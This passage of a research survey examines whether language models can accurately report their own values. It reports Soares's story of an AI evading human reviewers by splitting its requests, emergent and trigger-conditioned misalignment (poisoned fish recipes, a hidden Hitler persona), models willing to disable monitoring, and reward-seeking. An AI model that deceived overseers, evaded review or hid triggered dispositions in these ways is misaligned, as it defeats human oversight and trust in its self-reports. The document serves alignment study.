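These figures measure what the model wrote, so they do not show that it had stopped recognising its shortcuts. A model that recognised all of them but had learned to avoid certain words would produce the same figures. To show that the model did not know, researchers would need to question it in a setting where the penalty had not applied, or search its activations, and find that the information was missing. At the end of the run, the model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts. The accident is therefore evidence that the model's reports changed, but as far as anyone can tell, the model could still have reported the shortcuts it left out.

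This kind of pressure can also arise without a penalty on particular words. Some forms of reinforcement learning penalise a model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself, which could lead it to keep explaining its work as innocently as that version did, even after the work has changed.

### Deception without a deceptive thought

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, argues that a sufficiently capable system could end up deceiving people even if its developers had trained it out of deceptive thoughts as well as deceptive words. He calls this deep deceptiveness and illustrates it with a story.

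In the story, an AI designs biology experiments and sends the instructions to a laboratory run by people. Its training has left it with a mechanism that shuts down any thought leading towards deception. The operators review long sets of instructions before acting on them. The AI can't think about the review, because that would be a step towards evading it, but it can notice that long instructions lead to delays. It also has good general habits, such as investigating when a line of thought keeps stalling, and translating a problem that is hard to solve directly into an abstract form and searching for a solution there. So it represents the laboratory as a network of points and weighted connections, in which some points stand for operators and the weights reflect how carefully they check its work. The solution it finds is to wait for a particular weekday and send a dozen or so smaller requests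 first. The AI has found a way around the reviewers without taking any single step that looked like a deceptive thought.

Soares does not expect real systems to think in exactly this way. He argues that if deceiving the operators would help an AI achieve its aims, this is a fact about its situation, and an AI that is good at discovering useful facts could discover it in many ways. Developers can train the AI to avoid the obvious ways, but they can't remove its general problem-solving habits without crippling it. If he is right, success in making a weak system honest would be poor evidence that a stronger one will be honest.

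If someone had asked the AI in the story whether it was trying to evade oversight, it might have sincerely said no, because the training had removed the thought but left the incentive in place. But the AI later investigates why some of its thoughts keep failing, and begins to discover that there are things it can't think about directly.

Commenting on a draft of Soares's story, Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center objected that people who want honest AI mostly hope to train it to report its internal workings faithfully, rather than just penalise deception. Xu also read the story as being about an AI that fails to understand the consequences of its own actions. Soares replied that shallow training in honest reporting would have similar problems, because the hard part is getting a system to care about reporting what it already understands. On that view, the underlying problem is motivation,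 and better self-knowledge would not solve it.

Other readers proposed stronger safeguards. One imagined a check on plans that also rejects any attempt to get the benefits of deception under another description. An AI with such a thorough aversion would not look for loopholes, so it would find one only by accident. Another suggested that an AI could explicitly want to be honest, endorse that desire on reflection, and then use its full intelligence to spot subtle deception in its own plans. A third pointed out that deception is a relation between the AI and people, so the AI could recognise it as a bad outcome and avoid it through ordinary planning.

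These are good objections to Soares's version of the story, in which honesty amounts to a set of blocked thoughts, but they depend on developers being able to train a deeper desire for honesty. One participant doubted this was possible, arguing that an AI would need to be coherent and reflective before it could hold such a desire firmly, and that those properties would already make it dangerous.

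### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers can also install a trait without training on any example that shows it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the set-up. One model, the teacher, receives an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and then continues sequences of numbers, which contain no reference to cats. A second model, the student, trains only on those numbers, yet it sometimes picks up the obsession, naming the cat as its favourite animal and making cat puns. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also found it in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Schrodi and colleagues later found it in another small open model, Gemma-3-4B.

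Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect when teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers do not contain the trait as a hidden message. Their proof for an idealised case helps to explain why. Suppose the teacher's weights are the student's weights plus a small change, d, that gave the teacher the trait. Let J be the table showing how the model's outputs on the training inputs respond to each weight. On those inputs the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction JᵀJd. The inner product of this step with d is |Jd|², which can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change and usually moves some way towards it. This holds even if the training inputs have nothing to do with the trait. In the cat experiment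 the teacher had an instruction instead of altered weights, so the proof applies only loosely.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a common type of adapter. If so, developers may be able to avoid the danger by choosing another training method. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, which makes the original results on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 harder to explain, so the paper concentrates on open models.

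Subliminal learning does not by itself make a model wrong about its own traits. The student names cats when asked for its favourite animal, so its self-description changed along with its behaviour. Its developers, however, could read every training example without finding the trait. The student would be wrong about itself only if some other part of its training taught it a different answer.

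## Values that belong to other characters or appear only under later conditions

When a model describes its values, it is usually describing those of the Assistant, the character that post-training refines. If the same network can also produce other characters, the description may be accurate but omit values the system would act on in other circumstances.

Some evidence suggests that models' knowledge of themselves is centred on the Assistant character. Models can sometimes recognise text that they wrote. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) tested this with text that models wrote in the voices of various characters. The further a character was from the Assistant in the model's activations, the less often the Assistant claimed to have written that character's text. So when models seem to recognise their own writing, they may be recognising the Assistant's.

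Who a model means by "I" can also change. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 and given the persona of Paul in its instructions. When the software supplied those instructions only at the start of a session, the agent could later answer "I'm Claude" and treat Paul as the name of a bot, even though it still had the record of having been Paul.

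### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues put their account of characters in terms of probability. Pre-training gives the network a distribution over characters, which includes many possible versions of the Assistant. Post-training then shifts the distribution, with each training example acting as evidence about what the Assistant is like. For an example with input x and output y, the update is roughly

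P(c | x, y) ∝ P(c) · P(y | x, c)

Here c is a possible character, P(c) is how probable that character was beforehand, and P(y | x, c) is how likely it would be to answer x with y. Characters more likely to give that answer become more probable. This is an idealisation, and Marks and colleagues think a strict version of it goes too far.

Training still produces a distribution, so the text of a conversation can shift it again. The model therefore doesn't imply that the Assistant is one coherent character who stays the same in every context.

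In one experiment that fits this account, researchers trained a model to use outdated bird names. It then answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, saying for instance that the United States has 38 states. Another result suggests that a model's confession may not reveal a real goal. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. This goal is a stock example from writing about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded it. The network probably filled in a secret that a fictional AI might have.

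### Whether anything outside the Assistant has goals

People who accept that the Assistant is a character still disagree about what else might be steering the system. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views.

| View | What has goals | Is understanding the Assistant enough to predict the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Only the characters, which the network simulates without goals of its own | Yes |
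| Router | The characters and, in a limited sense, a simple mechanism that selects among them | Not entirely |
| Actor | Another human-like character, who is playing the Assistant | Only if the actor never distorts the part |
| Narrative | Arguably the story that the Assistant is in | No, since the story could turn a good character bad |
| Shoggoth (a monster from horror fiction) | The network itself, whose goals may be alien | No |

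Under the router view, a system needs the least complex mechanism to pursue a goal that none of its characters has. Suppose developers train a system to keep users engaged. The network could learn to detect when a user is losing interest and switch to a more engaging character. The system would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters cared about it.

Behaviour outside the chat format is evidence against the stronger shoggoth views. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given only the words "Please write me a poem about cats", without the usual conversation markers, it treated them as a line in a code file and continued the file. Marks and colleagues see no sign that models typically pursue coherent goals in such settings.

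A coin-flip test is harder to interpret because the Assistant's preferences somehow affected text in the user's voice. Researchers wrote a user's message that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it liked if a coin landed heads and one it disliked if the coin landed tails. They stopped just before the result and had the model continue the message. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, it favoured whichever result led to the preferred task, while its base model usually gave the two results about equal probability.

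The network itself may have acquired those preferences, the Assistant's traits may carry over to other characters, or the network may have learned to predict stories that go well for the Assistant. *Clement Dumas's Shortform* suggests that the Assistant has some power over the network that simulates it. The test doesn't distinguish between these explanations. But the preferences matched the Assistant's, so the result is not much evidence for alien goals.

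Researchers have also compared the internal features of models before and after post-training. In one study, fewer than 1% of the features were new, and the new ones often concerned behaviors such as refusing requests. This shows that post-training adds some features, but not that it adds goals. Current tools may be better at finding features that carry over from pre-training, which would make the change look smaller than it is.

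Networks with random starting weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning alone, so goal-directed behaviour does not have to come from a human-like character. But a language model already contains characters that pursue goals, and training can probably adapt one of these more easily than it can build something new. Marks and colleagues expect part of this argument to weaken as post-training grows.

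Owain Evans told 80,000 Hours that there is probably not much agency in current models outside their characters. A possible exception is the drive to get high scores, which the Assistant may in some sense find itself acting on. That would fit the apparent-success-seeking that Greenblatt describes, and it is about as close as any of these views comes to a "dark subconscious". *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) cautions that when a model deceives people in an experiment, the objective may have come entirely from its prompt or training. Its researchers know of no experiment showing that such an objective belongs to the model itself.

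### How a system can deceive when no character lies

Marks and colleagues describe how a system could mislead people even though each of its characters is honest. In their example, a network can produce Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the system to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to produce a version of Alice who lies, or it could learn to produce Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when someone mentions those Olympics. In the second case neither character lies, because Bob doesn't know the answer and Alice is never asked.

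The same could happen with values. Questions about ethics might bring out a character who would never sabotage a project, while long coding tasks bring out one who would. The character answering the questions would be right about itself, but its answer wouldn't describe the whole system. A lie detector might find nothing, as with other sincere errors. The system could still be unknowingly misaligned, in the sense that it predicts its own bad behaviour less well than its overseers do, since that definition doesn't depend on which character makes the prediction.

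### Emergent misalignment

Developers can change the Assistant's character without meaning to. In the best-known example, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning that narrow training on bad behaviour produces many other kinds of bad behaviour.

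Training on data other than code can have the same effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance or mathematics, among other subjects. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

Evans's explanation fits the persona selection model. Characters who are malicious about Python code but kind about everything else hardly appear in the text that models learn from. A generally malicious character fits the training examples about as well and is more probable to begin with. This explanation is plausible, but it came after the result. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so one could have explained the opposite result equally well if the model had stayed harmless. When Evans's team described the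 experiment to people without revealing the outcome, those people did not expect it.

Evidence from inside the models supports this explanation. Researchers at OpenAI broke GPT-4o's activations down into features, patterns that each tend to stand for one thing, and found one they called the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made misaligned answers more common, and suppressing it made them less common. The feature is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so fine-tuning seems to have drawn on a kind of character that the network could already represent. Other researchers found directions in activations, called persona vectors, that correspond to traits such as evil and sycophancy. Evans compares these vectors to knobs because researchers can use them to turn a trait up or down, but they don't explain how the model understands the trait.

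Models can sometimes detect their own emergent misalignment. Some wrote in their reasoning that they should adopt a "bad boy persona", and others rate themselves as more harmful than before. Developers can still miss it. Anthropic uses "helpful-only" models internally, which answer harmful requests so that staff can measure dangerous capabilities. According to Evans, some of these turned out to have malicious tendencies of their own that the company had neither intended nor known about.

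### Conditional misalignment

Developers can counter emergent misalignment by diluting the bad examples with good ones, training on good examples afterwards, or adding a prompt during training that makes the bad behaviour acceptable (inoculation prompting). Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that all three can make a model look aligned in standard tests but leave it misaligned when a prompt resembles the original training data.

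One experiment used recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. A version of GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20% fish recipes gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions. When the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The cue triggered general bad behaviour as well as bad recipes. For example, the model suggested stealing cargo when a user wanted quick money in the maritime industry.

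| Model and training | Cue in the test | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes | A fishing trip (one question) | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | An instruction to answer in a code template | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | The same template | Almost none | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for legitimate purposes | A note about preparing class materials | Almost none | 7.1% |

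The last row qualifies the earlier finding that a model stays harmless if users explicitly ask for the insecure code. This still roughly holds for GPT-4o, which gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the classroom note, but in GPT-4.1 the misalignment had become conditional.

Another experiment shows how a cue can change a self-report. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on a mostly ordinary dataset that included 90 harmless answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner, all in a distinctive format. During training, they added the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This worked in nine of ten training runs: without the prompt, the model almost never said Hitler when asked its name in the distinctive format. When the researchers put the prompt back, it said Hitler nearly every time. Some versions also said Hitler after the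 opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Each answer fairly described the character speaking at the time, but someone who asked only without the prompt would have learned nothing about the Hitler character.

These were small experiments with supervised fine-tuning, and the results depended on the details of training. When GPT-4.1 was trained on wrong answers it had written itself, 11.6% of its answers to the exact inoculation prompt were misaligned, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the effect. Dubiński and colleagues did not test full reinforcement learning, but Anthropic had earlier found a similar effect with it. After safety training on a model that had learned to cheat, misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests of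 the model as an agent.

The experiments measured what the models did with and without a cue. They don't establish whether a model in its ordinary state could have predicted the change, and we would need to know that before calling it unaware.

### Changing a model's picture of itself

If behaviour depends on which character the network takes the Assistant to be, training a model's picture of itself might change how it behaves. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) found that the interventions a model resists depend on what researchers have told the model it is. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such training on GPT-4.1 and two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Seed-OSS-36B.

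The researchers first made the models misaligned with datasets such as bad medical advice, risky financial advice and unpopular tastes in art. When asked "Who are you?" 100 times, most of the resulting models gave many different answers and often failed to name their real developer. Their ability to recognize their own writing generally fell to about chance. The main intervention trained this ability on 2,000 pairs of news summaries, in which the model learned to choose its own summary over one by Claude. The researchers then measured the models' truthfulness, answers to open questions, and willingness to disable monitoring or frame a colleague.

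Applied after the harmful training, self-recognition training reduced GPT-4.1's average misalignment score from 0.49 to near the original model's 0.03, but so did training on correct financial advice, correct medical advice or general knowledge. On Qwen it was the least effective of the four. It worked better as prevention. When the researchers applied it to GPT-4.1 before the harmful training, it was the only method that improved all four measures. On Qwen, training on correct advice beforehand made the effect of the risky financial advice worse. Self-recognition training was the most consistent method across models, though not the best in every case.

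The team also tried to damage the models' picture of themselves by labelling the summaries at random. This increased misalignment in Qwen and Seed. OpenAI's safety checks blocked the corresponding GPT-4.1 models, so the team has no measurements for them. Tagade and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment destabilises the Assistant's character rather than installing a coherent evil one. The philosophical paper *Where is the Mind?* (2026) instead points to an evil persona that recurs unprompted. Evans describes something in between, in which the old helpful character still appears some of the time, alongside several bad ones.

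The results with random labels suggest that a confused identity causes misalignment, but about half of those labels were wrong, and training on wrong answers can cause emergent misalignment by itself. A control with random labels on an unrelated task would help separate the two explanations. The interventions also worked less well on GPT-4.1 after it was trained on insecure code. That model had become worse at recognising its own writing, but it still usually named itself correctly unless the researchers asked it to answer as a Python string.

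The researchers also trained fresh copies of GPT-4.1 on what a misaligned version had said about itself. The copies became about as misaligned as that version, while training on the original model's self-reports had no similar effect. This may partly be subliminal learning, since teacher and student had the same base model. Even so, training a model on statements about itself can evidently change what it does, so training on words and training on deeds are less separate in practice than they would be if each had an independent loss. But none of these interventions trained a model to describe its values more accurately, and a model that can recognise its own summaries may still not know what it would do with power.

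### Dispositions that have never been active

A model with a fish-related trigger has its disposition before anyone mentions fish, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. The word "subconscious" suggests something already influencing behavior, like Freud's repressed thoughts, so it fits the disposition properly only once the trigger has activated it. Evans is fairly optimistic that tools for reading activations could detect when a bad character has taken over, but suspects that there may be little to find while the trigger is absent.

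Values that would form only after long reflection or a great increase in ability are harder to classify. Participants in *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety*, an online discussion of AI far more capable than people, disagree about them. One expects the motives that post-training rewards to persist as a model improves. If developers had rewarded a character who merely displayed good values, that character might turn against people once it had enough power, but it would have been "always misaligned, beneath the surface". Another replies that a more intelligent system would see more ways to interpret what it had learned to value, and might choose among them by its own standards. This participant gives the example of a believer who thinks goodness means serving God, loses their faith, and decides that goodness means caring about beings with experiences. It would be strange to say the believer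 had secretly held the later view all along.

The participants also disagree about where new values might come from. One argues that rewarding reasoning beyond the level of any human author will favour new circuits over those that simulate people, so the final system need not resemble the Assistant. The other side replies that such circuits are mostly for reasoning about particular subjects, and that bad goals are more likely to come from characters such as the relentless AI of fiction. Neither side proposes an experiment that would settle the disagreement.

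One way to tell whether a value that emerges on reflection was already latent in a model is to consider whether different lines of argument would lead to it. With its weights fixed, a model assigns definite probabilities to its possible answers after any given text, so in principle there is already a fact about what it would tend to conclude from a particular set of arguments. If nearly every line of argument led to the same unintended value, it would be reasonable to call that value latent in the present model. If different arguments led to different values, the model would be open to influence but would have no particular hidden value to report. If the change required further training, the value would belong to a later model with different weights, and the present model could at best try to predict it.

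## Where a learned preference is stored and why that decides whether it can be reported

A preference can shape a model's everyday choices, with no trigger or change of character, and still be missing from the model's description of itself. Similarly, Claude adds numbers by one method but describes the one taught in schools.

Anthropic's researchers could tell that this account was wrong because they had found parts of the real procedure and changed them. One feature is active when Claude adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. The same feature helps Claude predict the year 1995 when completing a reference to volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, even though nobody has asked for a sum. When the researchers swapped in the feature for two numbers ending in 9, Claude predicted 1998 instead.

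Nobody knows in such detail how a model stores a preference. Researchers can partly get around this by giving a model preferences they have chosen, then asking it what those preferences are.

### Preferences that a model cannot guess

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 shoppers with familiar names, such as a Macbeth who is looking for a condo. Each shopper chooses between two options that differ in five attributes, and has a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The score of an option x is

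U(x) = Σ pᵢ · (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the option's value on attribute i, minᵢ and maxᵢ are the ends of that attribute's range, pᵢ is the weight, and the sum runs over the five attributes. The shopper picks the option with the higher score.

The two hotels below come from a prompt in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026), which reports a later experiment with the same set-up. The shopper is Prometheus. The weights and ranges are invented for illustration.

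| Attribute | Hotel A | Hotel B | Width of range | Weight | Effect on A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to centre (miles) | 2.8 | 4.9 | 10 | −50 | +10.5 |
| Room size (square feet) | 458 | 428 | 400 | 20 | +1.5 |
| Guest rating (stars) | 4.0 | 3.1 | 4 | −40 | −9.0 |
| Noise (decibels) | 37 | 46 | 40 | 100 | −22.5 |
| Age (years) | 0 | 2 | 50 | 30 | −1.2 |
| Total | | | | | −20.7 |

Most people would choose hotel A, which is closer, bigger, better rated, quieter and newer. This Prometheus likes noise, so he chooses hotel B. A model that had learned his preferences and could describe them would report weights close to −50, 20, −40, 100 and 30.

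Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on 50 choices for each shopper. The training examples never mentioned the weights, which were random, so the models couldn't guess them from common sense. The researchers then had the models make new choices and calculated which weights best explained them. They asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute in separate conversations, so the models couldn't infer the answer by looking back at their choices.

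The correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights they used was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Before this training, the original models' reports were almost unrelated to the same weights. The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half of the shoppers and tested them on the other half, and the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Reports also became more accurate for new shoppers, whose preferences the models had to make up themselves.

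These are fairly good self-reports, but they may not be introspection, and Plunkett and colleagues leave this open. Training on a shopper's choices might create a preference and separately teach the model to describe it accurately. The description would then be true without depending on the preference, as when a model has learned to call itself a transformer. Morris and Plunkett (2025) call this problem "causal bypassing" in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. They expect such descriptions to fail more often in unfamiliar situations, where developers would most like to rely on them.

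It is also unclear whose preferences the model is reporting. It answers as Macbeth or Prometheus, so it may have learned their tastes much as a reader learns what a character in a play likes. The model still acquired this knowledge without reading it anywhere, but a character's tastes may be easier to state than a tendency of the Assistant's own.

### Good choices before good reports

GPT-4o's parameters are not public, so Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3, a family of open models, and examined the models' internals. They trained adapters on the choices of 100 shoppers and used two measures. Decision performance is the correlation between the preference weights behind the model's choices and those the researchers meant it to learn. Faithfulness is the correlation between the preference weights behind its choices and those it reports. A model that had learned the wrong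 preferences but described them correctly would score low on decision performance and high on faithfulness.

The main comparison is between two checkpoints, or saved copies, of one model with 32 billion weights. From checkpoint 1000 to checkpoint 3000, decision performance rose from 0.82 to 0.92. The faithfulness of the model's reports rose much more, from 0.25 to 0.83, although the researchers never trained the model to report anything.

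Before this training, all but the smallest model described their choices more accurately than chance, presumably because they used the same common sense to choose and to report. When the models learned random preferences, their choices changed quickly and their reports no longer matched. So training that doesn't include self-description can still make a model's self-descriptions less accurate, by changing the behaviour they describe.

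A model that learns to choose well does not always go on to describe its choices accurately. When Atkinson and colleagues trained five sizes of Qwen3 in the same way, all of them learned to choose well, but only the largest began to regain its earlier faithfulness. The 32-billion-weight model that did so much better came from a search over 15 sets of training settings, and the researchers picked it partly for its faithfulness. They also found that some 31-billion-weight versions of Google's Gemma-4 chose well but described their choices badly, while others did both well. Gemma-4's faithfulness either rose along with its decision performance, without a delay, or stayed low.

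All these models answered without writing out any reasoning. When the researchers let a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reason before answering, its faithfulness stayed fairly high throughout training, with no early collapse. They tried this in only one training run and do not explain the result. The model may have imagined some choices, noticed which options it favoured and inferred its preference weights from them, which would be more like observing its own behaviour than reading a stored preference. Either way, the model had some access to preferences that it could not report immediately.

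### Early and late layers

The adapter adds a few parameters to each of the model's 64 layers. To find out what had changed between checkpoints 1000 and 3000, Atkinson and colleagues switched it off in all layers before a certain point, or in all layers after it. They moved that point through the network and recorded how well the model's choices and reports still matched the intended weights. If most of the information about a preference is in a few layers, the match should change sharply as the point passes them. At the faithful checkpoint, the changes came five or six layers earlier than at the unfaithful one.

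This suggests the hypothesis that a model can describe a preference only if it is stored early enough in the network. Earlier layers can't use what later layers compute. Suppose the network already has machinery in its middle layers for putting preferences into words. A preference stored before those layers can influence both what the model chooses and what it says. If the preference is stored after them, it can still change the answer from hotel A to hotel B, but the model can't describe it because the machinery has already run.

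Atkinson and colleagues tested this by restricting which layers could store a preference. When they trained all 40 layers of a Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights, it learned to choose well but not to describe its choices. When they trained it again with adapters on only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, it still chose well, and its reports became much more faithful. The improvement might have come from training fewer weights, so they also tried freezing the early layers and training only the later ones. Faithfulness was about zero with the first 20 or more layers frozen, and negative with only the first 5, 10 or 15 frozen.

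This is better evidence than the comparison of checkpoints, because the researchers decided which layers could change. With only the first five layers frozen, training could still have stored the preference in layers 10 to 20, where preferences seem to be reportable, yet the model's reports were no better. Training apparently puts the preference, or much of it, in later layers when those layers are free to change. If larger models behave the same way, unreportable preferences might be a fairly ordinary result of training.

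The hypothesis explains the negative scores less well. Fully trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights had them too, even though they chose well. A negative score means that a model's reports tend to contradict its choices. For example, a model that picked noisy hotels for Prometheus might say that he wanted quiet. Atkinson and colleagues speculate that these smaller models hold their preferences only in the late, unfaithful form. But if a preference only arrived too late, we would expect the reports to be unrelated to it, so something else, still unknown, must be reversing them.

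Models seem to have a similar problem with some factual questions. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". A model typically identifies the performer, John Lennon, in its early layers and his spouse, Yoko Ono, in later ones. The researchers collected cases where a model could answer each half separately but failed on the whole, and suspected that the first answer had come too late for the layers that could have used it. They copied activations from later layers back into earlier ones, in effect giving the model more layers to work with. For up to 66% of the failures, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. That figure is generous because they tried many combinations, but the result does show that a model can have a piece of information and be unable to use it because of where it appears.

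Layers don't always work in that sequence, however. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, found that on questions with up to four steps, the final answer could often be read from a model's activations in earlier layers than the intermediate answers it was supposed to depend on. They saw no such reversal in two-step questions. If a model can recall several related facts at once, the depth at which a preference first appears may only partly determine whether the model can report it.

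### Whether choosing and reporting share a mechanism

Even when a preference is stored in the right layers, an accurate report of it might have some other cause. The report counts as introspection only if the preference helped cause it, a condition Atkinson and colleagues call grounding. To look for grounding, they needed models that chose equally well but differed in how well they described their choices.

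They made these by freezing the two checkpoints and training a very small extra adapter on top of each, with the same data, for one new shopper. They kept 32 pairs in which both models chose well but only the one built on the later checkpoint gave faithful reports. For each part of the extra adapter, they then estimated how much it contributed to the model's choices and how much it contributed to its reports. This gives two long lists of scores for each model, a for choices and b for reports, and the researchers compared them with

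similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

This attribution similarity is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions for both tasks, and about 0 if the two patterns are unrelated. It averaged 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. The scores also fit the hypothesis about layers. In the faithful models, layer 38 mattered most for both choices and reports. In the unfaithful models, layer 38 still mattered most for reports, but layer 49 mattered most for choices.

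The scores only approximate what each part does, so the researchers checked them by switching on the few parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task and measuring how much of the adapter's effect on the other task this restored. Faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than unfaithful ones to restore the same share of the effect.

The method is attractive because researchers can calculate the similarity without understanding the report or knowing whether it is true. But they can't yet use it to decide whether to believe a particular model. Scores varied so much among the faithful models that some overlapped with the unfaithful models' scores, so Atkinson and colleagues claim only that the method can distinguish groups of models. They also point out that a faithful model with a low score might be confabulating and happen to be right.

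A more serious worry is that all the faithful models shared one checkpoint and all the unfaithful models shared another, so anything else that changed in training between the two could explain the difference between the groups. The researchers avoided this problem in one test by comparing 100 shoppers within checkpoint 1000, which described some shoppers' preferences much better than others'. Similarity was higher for the shoppers it described well, but the correlation was only about 0.20 and barely distinguishable from zero.

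The experiments show fairly convincingly that limiting training to early layers made one model's reports more accurate, and that in these models choosing and reporting overlapped more when the reports were faithful. They do not identify the mechanism that puts preferences into words, or explain why preferences move to earlier layers in some training runs. A weighted sum of five listed attributes is also much simpler than a value such as wanting to look successful, which might involve many parts of a network and have no obvious name.

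### Information that a probe can find and the model does not report

Researchers can also look for unreported information directly by training a probe, a small classifier that reads one piece of information from a model's activations. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave the open model OLMo 3 32B nine short sentences and disturbed its activations while it read one of them. They asked the model to identify that sentence, and trained a probe to identify it from the activations at the point where the model would reply.

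The probe could easily find the information long before the model could report it. Early in pre-training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model was right 11.1% of the time, the same as guessing among nine sentences. By the end, the probe had reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%.

The model's success depended heavily on where the researchers introduced the disturbance. The finished model was right 89.6% of the time when they introduced it at the first layer, but only 37.7% of the time when they introduced one of the same relative size six layers later. As with preferences, the model reported earlier information better. But the probe's accuracy also fell, to 83.1%, so the later disturbance may have left a fainter trace at the point where the model answers.

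Rubin and colleagues also tried their probe on OLMo before any training, when its weights were still random, and the probe found the right sentence 37.2% of the time. A random network has learned nothing about its own activations, but the disturbance changes them as it passes through the layers, and a classifier with enough labelled examples can learn to detect those changes. So finding a preference with a probe when the model denies having it does not show that the model was using the preference, let alone concealing it.

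In other cases, a model seems to have the information but lack a learned connection between it and the words needed to report it. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, asked eight open models whether anything had altered their computation, and none did better than chance. Ferrara examined two of the models with probes, which detected the alterations with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy in the layer where they occurred. In later layers, including ones close to the output, the probes made no errors on a small test set. After a modest amount of training to report such alterations, one of these two models correctly classified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered cases in a test with new alterations.

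A preference could also form early enough to be reported and still go unreported because later layers favour a different answer. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) asked a 64-layer Qwen model whether they had injected a concept, meaning that they had added the concept's activation pattern to the model's processing. When they had, the activations around layers 58 to 62 strongly favoured "yes", but the last two or three layers weakened this signal and the model usually answered "no". Adding a text to the prompt about how models might notice such changes raised the probability of a correct "yes" from 0.3% to 39.9%, with few extra false alarms.

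Training can even suppress the words a model would need to report a learned preference. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained the small open model Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. When Agarwal asked which ingredients it would choose for a dish, the share of its lists that left out all five rose from 4% to about 90%. But when asked which ingredients it avoided that a traditional chef would use, the average number of the five it named fell from 0.48 to 0.16 after supervised fine-tuning and to 0.07 after reinforcement learning.

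The layers where the model stored this preference may have had little to do with its failure to report it. The trained models also became much worse at saying what other cooks use. Before training, the model named at least one of the five ingredients for 93% of dishes when asked what a professional chef would put in. Afterwards it did so for 36% or 14%, depending on the method. The reinforcement learning had penalised the names of these ingredients wherever they appeared, and a model that has learned not to write "butter" will struggle to say that it avoids butter. Someone could still detect the preference by asking the model what it would cook with and noticing which ingredients it left out.

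## Whether models can detect their own internal states

Researchers can check a model's answer about its internal states only if they already know what those states are, and they rarely do. Lindsey got around this by planting a state in the model and then asking about it.

### Concept injection

The planted state is a concept vector, a list of numbers that represents a concept at one layer of a particular model. To make the vector for "bread", Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about bread", recorded its activations just before it answered, and subtracted its average activations for the same request about other words. The difference should mostly represent bread, although it may also mean other things to the model. Lindsey then added the vector to the model's activations at the same layer during a different conversation:

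h′ = h + α · v

Here h is the model's ordinary activations, v is the concept vector and α is the strength of the injection. The text the model reads does not change.

In that conversation, a researcher tells the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so in half the trials. The researcher then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection starts just before this question and continues while the model answers. In control trials, the model reads the same text without an injection.

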